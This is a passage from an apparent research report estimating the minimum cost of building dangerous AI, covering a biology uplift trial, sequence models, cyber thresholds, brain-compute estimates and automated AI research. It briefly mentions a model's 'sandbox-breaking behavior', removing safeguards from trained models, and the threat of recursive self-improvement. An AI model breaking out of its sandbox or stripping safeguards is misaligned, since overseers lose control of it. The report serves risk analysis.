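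Nobody outside Anthropic can estimate a cost from its placements. The company's summary of Haiku 5.5 describes the training data only in general terms and doesn't state the training compute. If the CB-1 placement is correct, the minimum cost using methods known in October 2026 was no higher than the cost of one small commercial model. Some of Haiku 5.5's training data came from other models, so this would be the cost to a developer that can use existing models.

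Anthropic has not placed any of these models at CB-2, but the evidence is getting harder to interpret. The company called its judgement on Mythos 5 much less clear than its judgements on earlier models. In its review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR argues that the decision depends mainly on slow, expensive tests that people have to run. The newest automated test for this level that the reviewers knew of dated from that May.

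### The randomised trial

Most of the evidence so far comes from models answering questions on a screen. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps people working in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

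The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five standard laboratory tasks. Together the tasks use a harmless stand-in to model the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody gave the participants instructions or told them which materials to choose. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The preregistered main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. By the definition above, the measured uplift was −1.4 percentage points, but nine successes in total are too few to distinguish this from zero, or from a fairly large effect in either direction.

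Other results were more favourable to AI. In the easiest core task, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35). Applied to the internet group's 6.6% success rate, the core-task estimate implies an increase of about two percentage points, with an interval from a two-point decrease to a nine-point increase. Whether two points counts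 as "significant help" depends on where the threshold is set.

The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect of AI because success rates were lower than expected. The researchers had planned for rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and experts and skilled forecasters had also predicted rates that were too high, at 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the same kind of calculation, an 80% chance would require about 300 people in each group.

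The trial can be compared with the companies' levels in one case, because the AI group could use Claude Opus 4, the model Anthropic had guarded as a precaution. The trial gives no reason to think that Opus 4 turned novices into competent virologists, but it is too weak to show that Anthropic was wrong to be careful. It does give reason for scepticism when a company places a model at CB-1 or High mainly because of written tests. The models in the trial were already outperforming experts on such tests, yet participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because text is a poor way to teach skills that people normally learn by watching.

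The result may not hold for models from 2026. The models in the trial often gave wrong answers on the task that required analysing genetic sequences, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture, so more practised users might have done better. But uplift could also be smaller in reality than in the trial, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project.

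The trial also gives an idea of the running cost. The heaviest user of AI went through 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would need about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for this, or twelve minutes on one H100 at 40% utilisation. Generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does, so the real time would be longer, but the cost would still be only a few dollars. The main cost at this threshold is therefore training the model, or getting past the safeguards on one that a company has already trained.

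### Narrow biological models

A model can help with biology without being general. Some models learn from biological sequences, the strings of letters that represent DNA or proteins, as a language model learns from text. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the models were trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

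At the $1 million to $2.5 million per 10²⁴ FLOP worked out earlier, a training run at the general line would cost $100 million to $250 million, and one at the biological line $100,000 to $250,000. The rationale for the lower biological line is that a model that doesn't learn unrelated subjects can become useful to biologists with far less training. But that line was a trigger for reporting. No one had shown that a biological model becomes dangerous at 10²³ operations, so the lower figure is not an estimate of the minimum cost of a dangerous model.

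An estimate of the cheapest way AI could contribute to a catastrophe should include such a model, since the harm doesn't depend on how broadly the model was trained. But a sequence model on its own should probably be left out of an estimate for dangerous *general* AI, because it can't plan a project or explain to a beginner what went wrong in the laboratory. It helps people who already know what to ask for, and its uplift to a novice could be close to zero.

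Results for Haiku 5.5 fit this view. In one part of a test, the small model predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than two of Anthropic's much more capable models. But it had trouble using its predictions to design new sequences, and struggled with long, open-ended research. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses limit how far it could substitute for human experts.

The two kinds of system are harder to separate, however, because they can work together. A general model could run a narrow one as a tool and supply the planning and explanation that the narrow one lacks. Hong and colleagues mention Biomni Lab, a biology-specific system that makes significantly fewer errors in sequence analysis, a weak point of the models in their trial. A fairly cheap general model with good tools might therefore reach a threshold that it would miss alone. An estimate of the minimum cost of general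 AI should assume the system has any tools its user could get, and include their cost.

A product's name doesn't reliably show whether a model is specialised or general. GPT-Rosalind-6 sounds specialised, but it has the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main general model, and OpenAI did no further training for it. The two differ in what they will answer and who may use them. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the biological-risk questions, while Astra refused 29.2% and got 63.3% right. Since both have learned the same things, the 15-point gap between their scores comes from refusals. GPT-Rosalind-6's training cost is therefore the same as Astra's and can't be used to estimate how cheap a truly narrow model could be.

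### Cyber offence

Help with hacking raises the same questions about actor and baseline. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the risk partly as uplift, meaning that AI could significantly lower the barriers to entry for malicious actors. Yet the company's Critical level for cybersecurity doesn't mention a human attacker. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), a model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them with no human involved. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. This definition doesn't need to specify how skilled the user is, because the model does the hacking itself.

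It also makes testing much easier, because a computer can check whether an attack worked and testers can repeat the experiment as often as they like. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test uses 1,829 software flaws that other people had already published. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, 81.3%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If the flaws are treated as independent, the 8.3-point difference has a standard error of about 1.2 points. In the laboratory trial, the difference was 1.4 points, with a standard error of nearly four.

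This precision applies only to the models' ability, not to uplift. To measure uplift, testers would also need to know how many of the flaws a hacker would find with ordinary tools. Some published flaws may also have appeared in a model's training data, which weakens a test built on them.

OpenAI states its Critical placements in cybersecurity as findings. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it wrote that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. About eight weeks later it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper general model that also meets that threshold. OpenAI says Terra matches Astra on a benchmark of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token. If both placements are right, the price of using a model with this ability fell about tenfold in two months, though prices don't directly measure costs and OpenAI sells both models with safeguards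 meant to block attacks.

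## Broad superhuman ability as the threshold

Many people who worry about AI have in mind a system better than the best humans at most intellectual work, which is a more general ability than helping with a weapon or a break-in. No existing system is agreed to qualify, so no developer's spending can serve as an upper bound on the cost. The main evidence is the human brain, and estimates based on it range from one gaming PC to a training run that no civilisation could afford.

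### How high to set the bar

Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, wrote *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the essay with the gaming-PC estimate. He sets the threshold at a system that can invent new science and technology as well as John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory and design early computers. He chose it partly because he thinks one or a few systems at that level could plan and carry out a catastrophe.

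Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the Open Philanthropy foundation, used the term "transformative AI", which in 2020 she pictured as a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of improving AI would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate other science too. Her later view is close to a different threshold, AI research automation.

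MIRI's draft treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, which usually means a system far beyond the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A single system as capable as von Neumann wouldn't qualify, although many fast copies working together might.

The forecasting site Metaculus has asked how much computing power an AI will need to reach parity with humans, and it uses a test to define parity. Byrnes considers that test much easier than matching von Neumann. He thinks an AI could plausibly pass it and still be a paradigm shift away from any AI that directly threatens humanity's survival.

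An AI might be dangerous even if it were less capable than von Neumann. One reader of Byrnes's essay argued that systems with an IQ of 130 to 150 could greatly advance research without human help if they thought much faster than people do.

### From synapses to one graphics card

The usual starting point for brain-based estimates is work by Joe Carlsmith, summarised in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. He gave most weight to one that counts signals between neurons. A neuron signals by sending electrical pulses, called spikes, across its connections to other neurons, which are called synapses. The amount of computing is then

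FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse

| | Synapses | Spikes per second | FLOP per spike | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of Carlsmith's range | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 1 | 10¹³ |
| High end of Carlsmith's range | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 100 | 10¹⁷ |
| Byrnes's values | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 to 1 | 1 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |

One FLOP per spike is enough for a simple model in which each spike slightly raises or lowers the next neuron's readiness to fire. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOPs per spike in case the real process is more complicated. He expected learning to fit within the same range, and other kinds of signalling, such as slow chemical signals, to add little.

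Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. That is about one H100's peak 16-bit speed. He puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s, or about a million H100s, at under 10%.

His other methods show how uncertain this is. One takes a part of the brain that computers can imitate and scales up to the whole brain. An early estimate, which assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, scales up to between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Estimates based on neural networks that predict the retina's actual output scale up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s, though these networks may use far more computation than the task requires.

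None of these figures is a minimum, since the brain is only one working system. Paul Christiano has called it conceivable that an intelligence no smarter than a crow, but designed to do science, would outcompete people at it.

Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's method but argues for lower values. He considers 10¹⁴ synapses a much better guess than 10¹⁵, partly because the higher number seems to come from an unexplained figure in a talk. He also favours a spike rate near 0.1 per second. He uses 1 FLOP per spike, pointing to a model in which neurons mostly do simple logic (ANDs and ORs).

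He then argues that engineers who understood the brain's learning algorithm could write it directly for a silicon chip and wouldn't need to simulate neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly much faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. Byrnes guesses that writing the algorithm directly might reduce the computation by a factor of 100, and admits that he gives no justification for that number. This would lower his range in the table to between 10¹¹ and 10¹² FLOP/s. He settles on 10¹⁴ anyway and calls it a very conservative upper bound.

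Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, can do 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is close enough. He therefore gives a 75% probability that one PC with this card could run a von Neumann-level system at human speed, and 85% that a high-end gaming PC sold in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or better.

Both probabilities assume an algorithm that nobody knows yet. They apply three years after it becomes widely known how to build such a system, and Byrnes is quite confident that building one will take important new ideas. The 75% is therefore not the probability that somebody could run dangerous AI on a gaming PC today, or by any particular date.

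He thinks that if he is wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, the most likely reason is that researchers never find one of the brain's important tricks and compensate with a much larger machine. Others think he underestimates how much computation the brain does. Davidad, another AI researcher, argued for 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second. With 10¹⁴ synapses, that comes to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or the computing power of over a thousand RTX 4090s.

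### Whether the mind would fit in memory

A chip also has to store the system's knowledge, and this is probably the weakest part of the gaming-PC argument. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores about 10 gigabytes or less. He reasoned that roughly a tenth of the cortex holds the sort of knowledge a language model has, such as vocabulary and facts. He guessed that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, holds a hundred times as much of this knowledge as a person and would compress to 100 gigabytes. That implies about 1 gigabyte for a tenth of the cortex and 10 for all of it. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also accumulate about 10 gigabytes.

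An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory and can read 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read all 10 gigabytes a hundred times a second. People seem to use only a small part of what they know at any moment, which would make the job easier still.

In June 2024 Byrnes corrected the estimate after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, an American savant who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Those books alone might take up 3 gigabytes as well-compressed text, or considerably more. Byrnes now feels comfortable only with a limit of about 100 gigabytes. He kept his 75%, saying he had already left room for errors of this size. But 100 gigabytes doesn't fit on the card, so the program would need five cards, or would have to keep most of its knowledge in the PC's slower main memory and fetch what it needs.

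Ten or even 100 gigabytes looks tiny compared with 10¹⁴ synapses, and some critics think the synapse count is the better guide. A computer engineer who works on AI chips allowed one byte for each of 68 trillion connections, or 68 terabytes in total. By his estimate, that would take about 960 A100 chips, which would cost $24 million, or perhaps $50 million for the whole system.

Byrnes replies that the brain stores the same thing many times. Each small patch of the visual cortex has to learn separately to detect an edge, while a program can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere. Ordinary image-recognition networks already do this on a single chip, so he seems right about vision. But vision takes up only 18% of the cortex, and he says he has no similarly simple explanation for most of the rest.

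Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brains and AI hardware, makes a more technical case for about 1,000 GPUs. A GPU reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies large, full tables of numbers. The brain's connections are sparse, so a full table of them would be mostly zeros, and Cannell thinks a GPU would need about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to process it. A GPU running a single mind would also spend most of its time waiting for memory. At one byte per operation, 10¹⁴ operations a second would take the combined memory bandwidth of 100 RTX 4090s. He accepts that the brain's knowledge might compress a lot, but says using it would then take more computing.

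Cannell and Byrnes disagree less if the danger involves many copies. In Cannell's account, the thousand GPUs needed for one mind could run about a thousand instances of it at once, because the instances share one set of stored connections. Each instance then needs about one GPU, which is close to Byrnes's estimate. The two still differ by a factor of a thousand on how many GPUs the smallest workable system needs, which is the number that matters for someone with one computer and no budget.

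Yudkowsky's suggestion of a 1995 home computer is far below all of these estimates, and Byrnes knew of no written argument for it. The earlier objections about handling live video and fitting into 16 megabytes concerned the older Intel 286, and the video objection is weaker for a 1995 machine. Video at 640 by 480 pixels and 30 frames a second is about 9 million pixels a second. A few operations on each pixel would overwhelm a 286, but a 100-megahertz Pentium from 1995 could manage them. Memory is the bigger problem, since 16 megabytes was still a good amount for a home computer in 1995, and Byrnes's 10 gigabytes is about 600 times that. For Yudkowsky to be right, human knowledge would have to be far more compressible than Byrnes thinks, or a program would have to be able to work out most facts whenever it needed them.

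### Training one from scratch

If a system learned as people do, its training would resemble the first twenty years of a life. Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, so at Byrnes's running estimate

10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 6.3 × 10⁸ s ≈ 6 × 10²² FLOP

OpenAI used about five times as much compute to train GPT-3. At the $1 million to $2.5 million per 10²⁴ FLOP worked out earlier, the run would cost $60,000 to $160,000. Sixteen H100s would finish it in about four months at 40% utilisation, if the learning could be divided among the chips. That isn't certain, because a child has only one stream of experience and later lessons build on earlier ones.

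Cotra made a similar calculation, which she called the "lifetime anchor", in her 2020 report on when transformative AI would arrive. Byrnes describes it in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021). Cotra multiplied Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by thirty years of learning, or about 10⁹ seconds, to get 10²⁴ FLOP. She then multiplied this by a factor centred on 1,000 to get 10²⁷ FLOP, on the grounds that human technology is usually less efficient than biology and that AI models need far more data than a person sees in a lifetime.

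Even so, she gave this anchor a weight of only 5%, because she thought some well-funded company would already have done that training if it were so cheap. In 2019 DeepMind had used 10²³ FLOP on AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, and a company could have afforded much more.

Byrnes answers that companies can't use an algorithm nobody has discovered. He also argues that the factor of 1,000 counts the same inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith had already converted the brain's activity into operations on a chip. By Byrnes's rough figures, a computer simulating a brain would use about 200 kilowatts and a real brain uses 20 watts, so the estimate already makes the machine 10,000 times less energy-efficient. Byrnes would expect a factor well below 1 after a few years of improvement. He considers it plausible (a probability above roughly 25%) that training would cost less than $10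 million.

The argument about double counting seems right for hardware, but it doesn't cover the extra data, which Carlsmith's conversion leaves out. Byrnes removes the need for extra data by assuming an algorithm that learns from as little data as a brain does, though he says he doesn't exactly believe all of his assumptions. Cotra's factor is reasonable for deep learning as practised in 2020, while Byrnes's is reasonable for a machine that learns like a brain.

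Finding the new algorithm would also cost money, though Byrnes expects the later stages to be cheap. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that a new approach might go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence with 0 to 30 person-years of research. At $500,000 per person-year, 30 person-years would cost $15 million, a hundred times the price of the training run above. Language models have taken far more work than that, and he admits that his view is unusual.

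Cotra's main anchors were much higher. They asked how much compute it would take to train a neural network about as large as the brain with the methods of 2020. The answer depends heavily on how long the system must act before it finds out whether it did well. A model that predicts the next word finds out almost at once, but one that learns to run research projects might wait for weeks. The compute is roughly

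FLOP per second of thought × seconds per training example × number of examples

A reader commenting on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra's 2022 revision, gives her median as 22 trillion examples. The two rows that combine this figure with Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s illustrate the effect of longer examples and are not Cotra's own totals. The last row is her highest anchor, as reported in Scott Alexander's blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). It counts all the computing that animal brains did during evolution, most of it in nematode worms.

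| Basis | Training compute | Cost at $1 million to $2.5 million per 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years at Byrnes's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 6 × 10²² FLOP | $60,000 to $160,000 |
| Cotra's lifetime anchor, before the factor of 1,000 | 10²⁴ FLOP | $1 million to $2.5 million |
| Cotra's lifetime anchor, after it | 10²⁷ FLOP | $1 billion to $2.5 billion |
| 22 trillion examples of one second | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | $22 billion to $55 billion |
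| 22 trillion examples of one hour | 8 × 10³¹ FLOP | $80 trillion to $200 trillion |
| All of animal evolution | 10⁴⁵ FLOP | No conceivable budget |

These anchors are now mostly of historical interest. Cotra combined them into a weighted average to forecast a date and did not intend them as minimum costs. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but defended the method as a way of setting limits on the date.

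Cotra's forecast was too slow, which Alexander attributes mainly to faster algorithmic progress than she assumed. She had taken a rate of improvement from one paper about image recognition and adjusted it down to about 30% a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, later estimated the rate at about 200%, meaning the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of three each year. Including faster growth in spending and longer training runs, the total improvement was 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold she had expected.

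Cotra's 2020 forecast was centred on the 2050s. Her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her reasons for the change included the lower bar, surprisingly fast progress and the possibility that training on short examples would be enough. In 2023, Tom Davidson extended her model to include AI that speeds up AI research and got a median of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's version in 2025, it gave 2030.

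Cotra has continued to find her forecasts too slow. In January 2026 she gave a 5% chance that AI would outdo top human experts by the end of that year. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), on Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that by early March her January forecast of how long a software task AI could complete already looked clearly too conservative. Some forecasters now start from measured AI performance instead of the human brain. The model behind *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) uses METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete to set the compute needed to automate coding.

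Existing models provide a rough test of the lifetime anchor. If 10²⁷ FLOP had been enough in 2020, and the requirement then fell threefold each year, about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have been enough in 2024. Meta used three times that much to train Llama 3.1 405B that year, and the model did not transform the economy. The anchor's central value was therefore probably too low for known methods, although Cotra put a wide range around it. The test isn't evidence against Byrnes's estimate, because nobody has tried the algorithm he has in mind.

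### Twenty or several hundred million

Byrnes's ratio of about 20 between training a system and running it for a year, and Karnofsky's of several hundred million, differ by about seven orders of magnitude. For a language model, the ratio follows from the rules given earlier, 6 FLOP per parameter for each training token and 2 for each token in use. The number of parameters cancels out:

ratio = 3 × training tokens ÷ tokens processed in a year

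Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. One copy working at ten tokens a second, a rough guess at human speed, would process about 315 million tokens in a year, so the ratio of its training compute to a year's running compute is about 150,000. That is far from both 20 and 300 million. A model with a ratio of 20 would have to learn everything from about 2 billion tokens. A ratio of 300 million would require training on the equivalent of about 3 × 10¹⁶ tokens, about 2,000 times what Meta used.

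The dispute is therefore mostly about how much experience an AI needs. A commenter under Cotra's update estimates that people learn language from the equivalent of a few billion tokens, which fits the ratio of 20 quite well. This estimate leaves out the huge amount of sight and sound that people also take in.

Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI forecasting, has suggested that brains may be unusual here because lifespans limit how much data they can learn from. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, published in 2022, a language model makes the best use of its training compute when its data grows in proportion to its size. If the same law held for brains, a network as large as the human brain ought to learn for millions of years. Our ancestors died long before that, so evolution may have favored a large brain that learns from little data. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this, but doubts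 that it is most of the explanation. He suspects that the brain uses a different kind of algorithm, to which the law wouldn't apply.

Shulman's explanation implies that an AI developer, who can collect far more text than a person could read, could train a network much smaller than a brain for much longer. Such a system would need less compute to run than a brain-based estimate implies, but training it could take as much compute as that estimate implies, or more. Shulman estimates that a brain does about 10²³ FLOP of work in thirty years, compared with GPT-3's 3 × 10²³, and argues that the total matters more than how it is divided between the network's size and its training time. If that is right, an estimate should not combine the compute needed to run a very small model with the training time of a human. Byrnes's figure of 6 × 10²² FLOP takes both quantities from the brain, but a system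 that runs on his lower figures of 10¹¹ or 10¹² FLOP/s might require more than twenty years of learning.

### Why an easier test might need a bigger model

At the time of Byrnes's essay, the median estimate from 108 Metaculus forecasters was that human-parity AI would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration. That is about 300 H100s at their 16-bit peak, and 3,000 times the 10¹⁴ FLOP/s that Byrnes considers more than enough to match von Neumann. Yet he thinks the Metaculus test is much easier than matching von Neumann. He suggests that developers might pass the test by brute force, with something like today's language models but far larger, and that matching von Neumann will take new ideas that also make the system smaller.

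Taken literally, an easier ability can't have a higher minimum cost. Any system that does the harder thing can also do the easier one, so whatever it costs is enough for both:

cost floor of the easier ability ≤ cost floor of the harder ability

This holds for the floor in principle, and also for the floor with known methods if both sides refer to the same date. The inversion appears only when someone compares the easier test under today's methods with the harder one under methods nobody has found yet.

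Suppose developers pass the Metaculus test in 2028 with a giant language model, and passing it in 2033 takes at least 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Suppose also that somebody publishes a brain-like algorithm in 2040, and by 2043 a von Neumann-level system runs on 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Both estimates would be correct for their own dates. In 2043, passing the Metaculus test would take no more than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, because the new system could pass it.

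The inequality requires the harder ability to include the easier one, which a written test doesn't guarantee. Byrnes guesses that GPT-3 held a hundred times as much factual knowledge as a person. A brilliant system with a human-sized memory could fail an exam that covered everything from insects to celebrity gossip, while a large model that never had an original idea could pass it. Such an exam would have a bigger minimum, but that would be the minimum for knowing a great many facts.

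## Automation of AI research as the threshold

An AI system that can do AI research may never harm anyone directly, but Barnett counts it as catastrophically dangerous if it could develop a successor capable of catastrophic harm. He suspects that developers will be especially tempted to build such systems because the danger is less apparent.

This threshold differs in kind from the other three because a system that crosses it can find better algorithms, and so lower the minimum cost of reaching the others. An AI system doesn't make AI cheaper to build by copying itself or answering a novice's questions about biology. A system that can automate AI research would also weaken any restriction aimed at human researchers.

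### What an automated researcher costs to use

Someone who wants a dangerous system and leaves the research to AI has four bills to pay. If the research succeeds, they add up to an upper bound:

cost floor of the dangerous system ≤ researcher system + running its copies + experiments + training the successor

A system that can automate AI research costs nothing to someone who can download or steal it. A system with broad superhuman ability could also do AI research, so the minimum cost of automating research can't be higher than the minimum cost of superhuman ability. If automated research does lead to superhuman ability, the difference between the two minimums can't exceed the other three costs combined.

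OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how the company's researchers use AI agents, gives the best public figures on running costs. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher by usage was using more than $600 of AI output a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, these amounts exceed $150,000 and $1.75 million per person. Ten researchers at the 90th percentile would therefore use about $17.5 million of AI output a year, with agents that still depend on human researchers.

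A group using its own hardware could run only a limited number of copies. With a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored could generate about 32,000 tokens a second at 40% utilisation. That is enough for about 640 agents at 50 tokens a second each. The real number would be lower, because 40% is a utilisation rate for training rather than for generating text. By comparison, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform.

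Chips that are running agents also can't run experiments, which may be the largest expense. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI spent 10% of its 2024 research compute on final training runs and 90% on experiments. Other researchers found similar ratios at Chinese companies. If the ratio also held for a small developer, one that spent $1 million to $2.5 million on a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would spend another $9 million to $22.5 million on experiments.

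### From research intern to automated researcher

People mean very different things by automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by the Georgetown University research centre CSET on its 2025 workshop, uses "AI R&D automation" for any use of AI that speeds up AI research and development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is about systems that could fully build their own successors. The AI companies measure several levels of automation between these two.

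OpenAI's lower grade is the "research intern", and its higher grade is the automated AI researcher. Fortune (2026) describes the automated researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

Anthropic uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction, and at AL4, Claude "leads". Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic rated its own work on this scale by examining internal records, including Slack messages.

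Another measure is whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) covers Anthropic's latest answer, from its August risk report.

| Grade | What it requires | Latest figure | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research intern | Carrying out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Reached by September 2026 | OpenAI |
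| Claude "leads" (AL4) | Completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% of AI research and development work in August 2026, under 1% in February | Anthropic |
| Sustained doubling of pace | Research that keeps moving twice as fast as it would without AI | Not reached by August 2026, though research was "significantly faster" | Anthropic |
| Automated researcher | Setting research questions and running experiments with less supervision | Target date of March 2028 | OpenAI |
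| Full autonomy (AL5) | Finding a problem, then developing, testing and deploying a solution with nobody involved | None of the work measured | Anthropic |

These grades don't convert into one another. Claude could lead a quarter of the work and barely change the pace if that quarter wasn't the bottleneck. According to Anthropic's 2026 figures, its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and staff surveyed in the spring estimated that their productivity had risen about fourfold. But the company doesn't believe its research is moving twice as fast.

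A cost floor depends as much on the price of AI labour as on its quality. Cunningham and colleagues call AI research "automatable" only when AI can make improvements at least as good as human researchers' at equal cost. An AI system that needs $10 million of computing to replace one researcher would be of no use to a small group, though a rich company might still want it.

This report's definition, little or no human labour, is closest to AL5. No known system meets it, so no working example gives an upper bound on its cost. OpenAI's intern gives a bound for that lower grade, but nobody outside the company can calculate it because OpenAI's account doesn't include the models' training compute.

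### Outside checks

All the figures in the table come from companies measuring themselves. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and found that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, question wording and framing, and cited earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. This seems important for choosing a threshold, because if a developer waits for full autonomy before taking precautions, most of the acceleration could already have happened.

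There is little independent evidence on whole research projects. Cunningham and colleagues cite Si and colleagues (2025), who found that AI-generated ideas for AI research were rated highly compared with people's ideas. They also cite Trehan and Chopra (2026), whose *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports weaknesses in both taste and execution from four attempts at autonomous research. Four attempts are too few to give a success rate, but they are closer to what this threshold requires than ratings of ideas, because an automated researcher also has to carry out its ideas.

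*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) explains that benchmarks don't measure how much of their AI research companies have automated, and that models quickly reach the top scores. The paper proposes 14 measures for companies to track, including controlled experiments, staff surveys and records of how research is done. Some of these would help estimate the minimum cost, but the most useful number may be how much companies spend running AI for their own research, on which Cunningham and colleagues found no public data.

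### The feedback argument

The case for treating this threshold as the most dangerous one is that AI research could feed on itself. AI systems find better algorithms, which make the next systems more capable, and those find better algorithms again. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow once a machine could design better machines. It does not follow without further premises:

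1. AI can supply the labour of AI research.
2. More of this labour produces better algorithms.
3. Each improvement doesn't make the next one too much harder to find.
4. Experiments don't hold the research back.

The third premise is usually stated in terms of r, the return to research, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. An algorithm is more efficient if it needs less training compute to reach a given level of ability.

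Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, that a doubling of efficiency doubles the amount of AI labour those chips provide, and that nothing else limits progress. To double efficiency once more, the researchers must then put in 2^(1/r) times as much effort as they did for the previous doubling. They have twice the workforce to do it, so

time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

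If r is 2, the next doubling takes 1.41 times the effort, and a workforce twice as large finishes it in 71% of the time. If r is 0.5, the next doubling takes four times the effort, so the larger workforce needs twice as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year. Its last column shows how long a thousandfold improvement takes. An actor would need that much improvement if a dangerous system required a thousand times as much compute as they could afford.

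| r | First four doublings, in months | Thousandfold improvement (ten doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | About 1,000 years |

With r at 2, the doubling times shrink so fast that efficiency would become infinite after about 41 months. This is impossible, so progress would have to slow before then, perhaps because the algorithms approached the theoretical limit on efficiency. With r at 0.5, full automation produces a few quick gains and then almost nothing.

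### Whether AI can supply the labour

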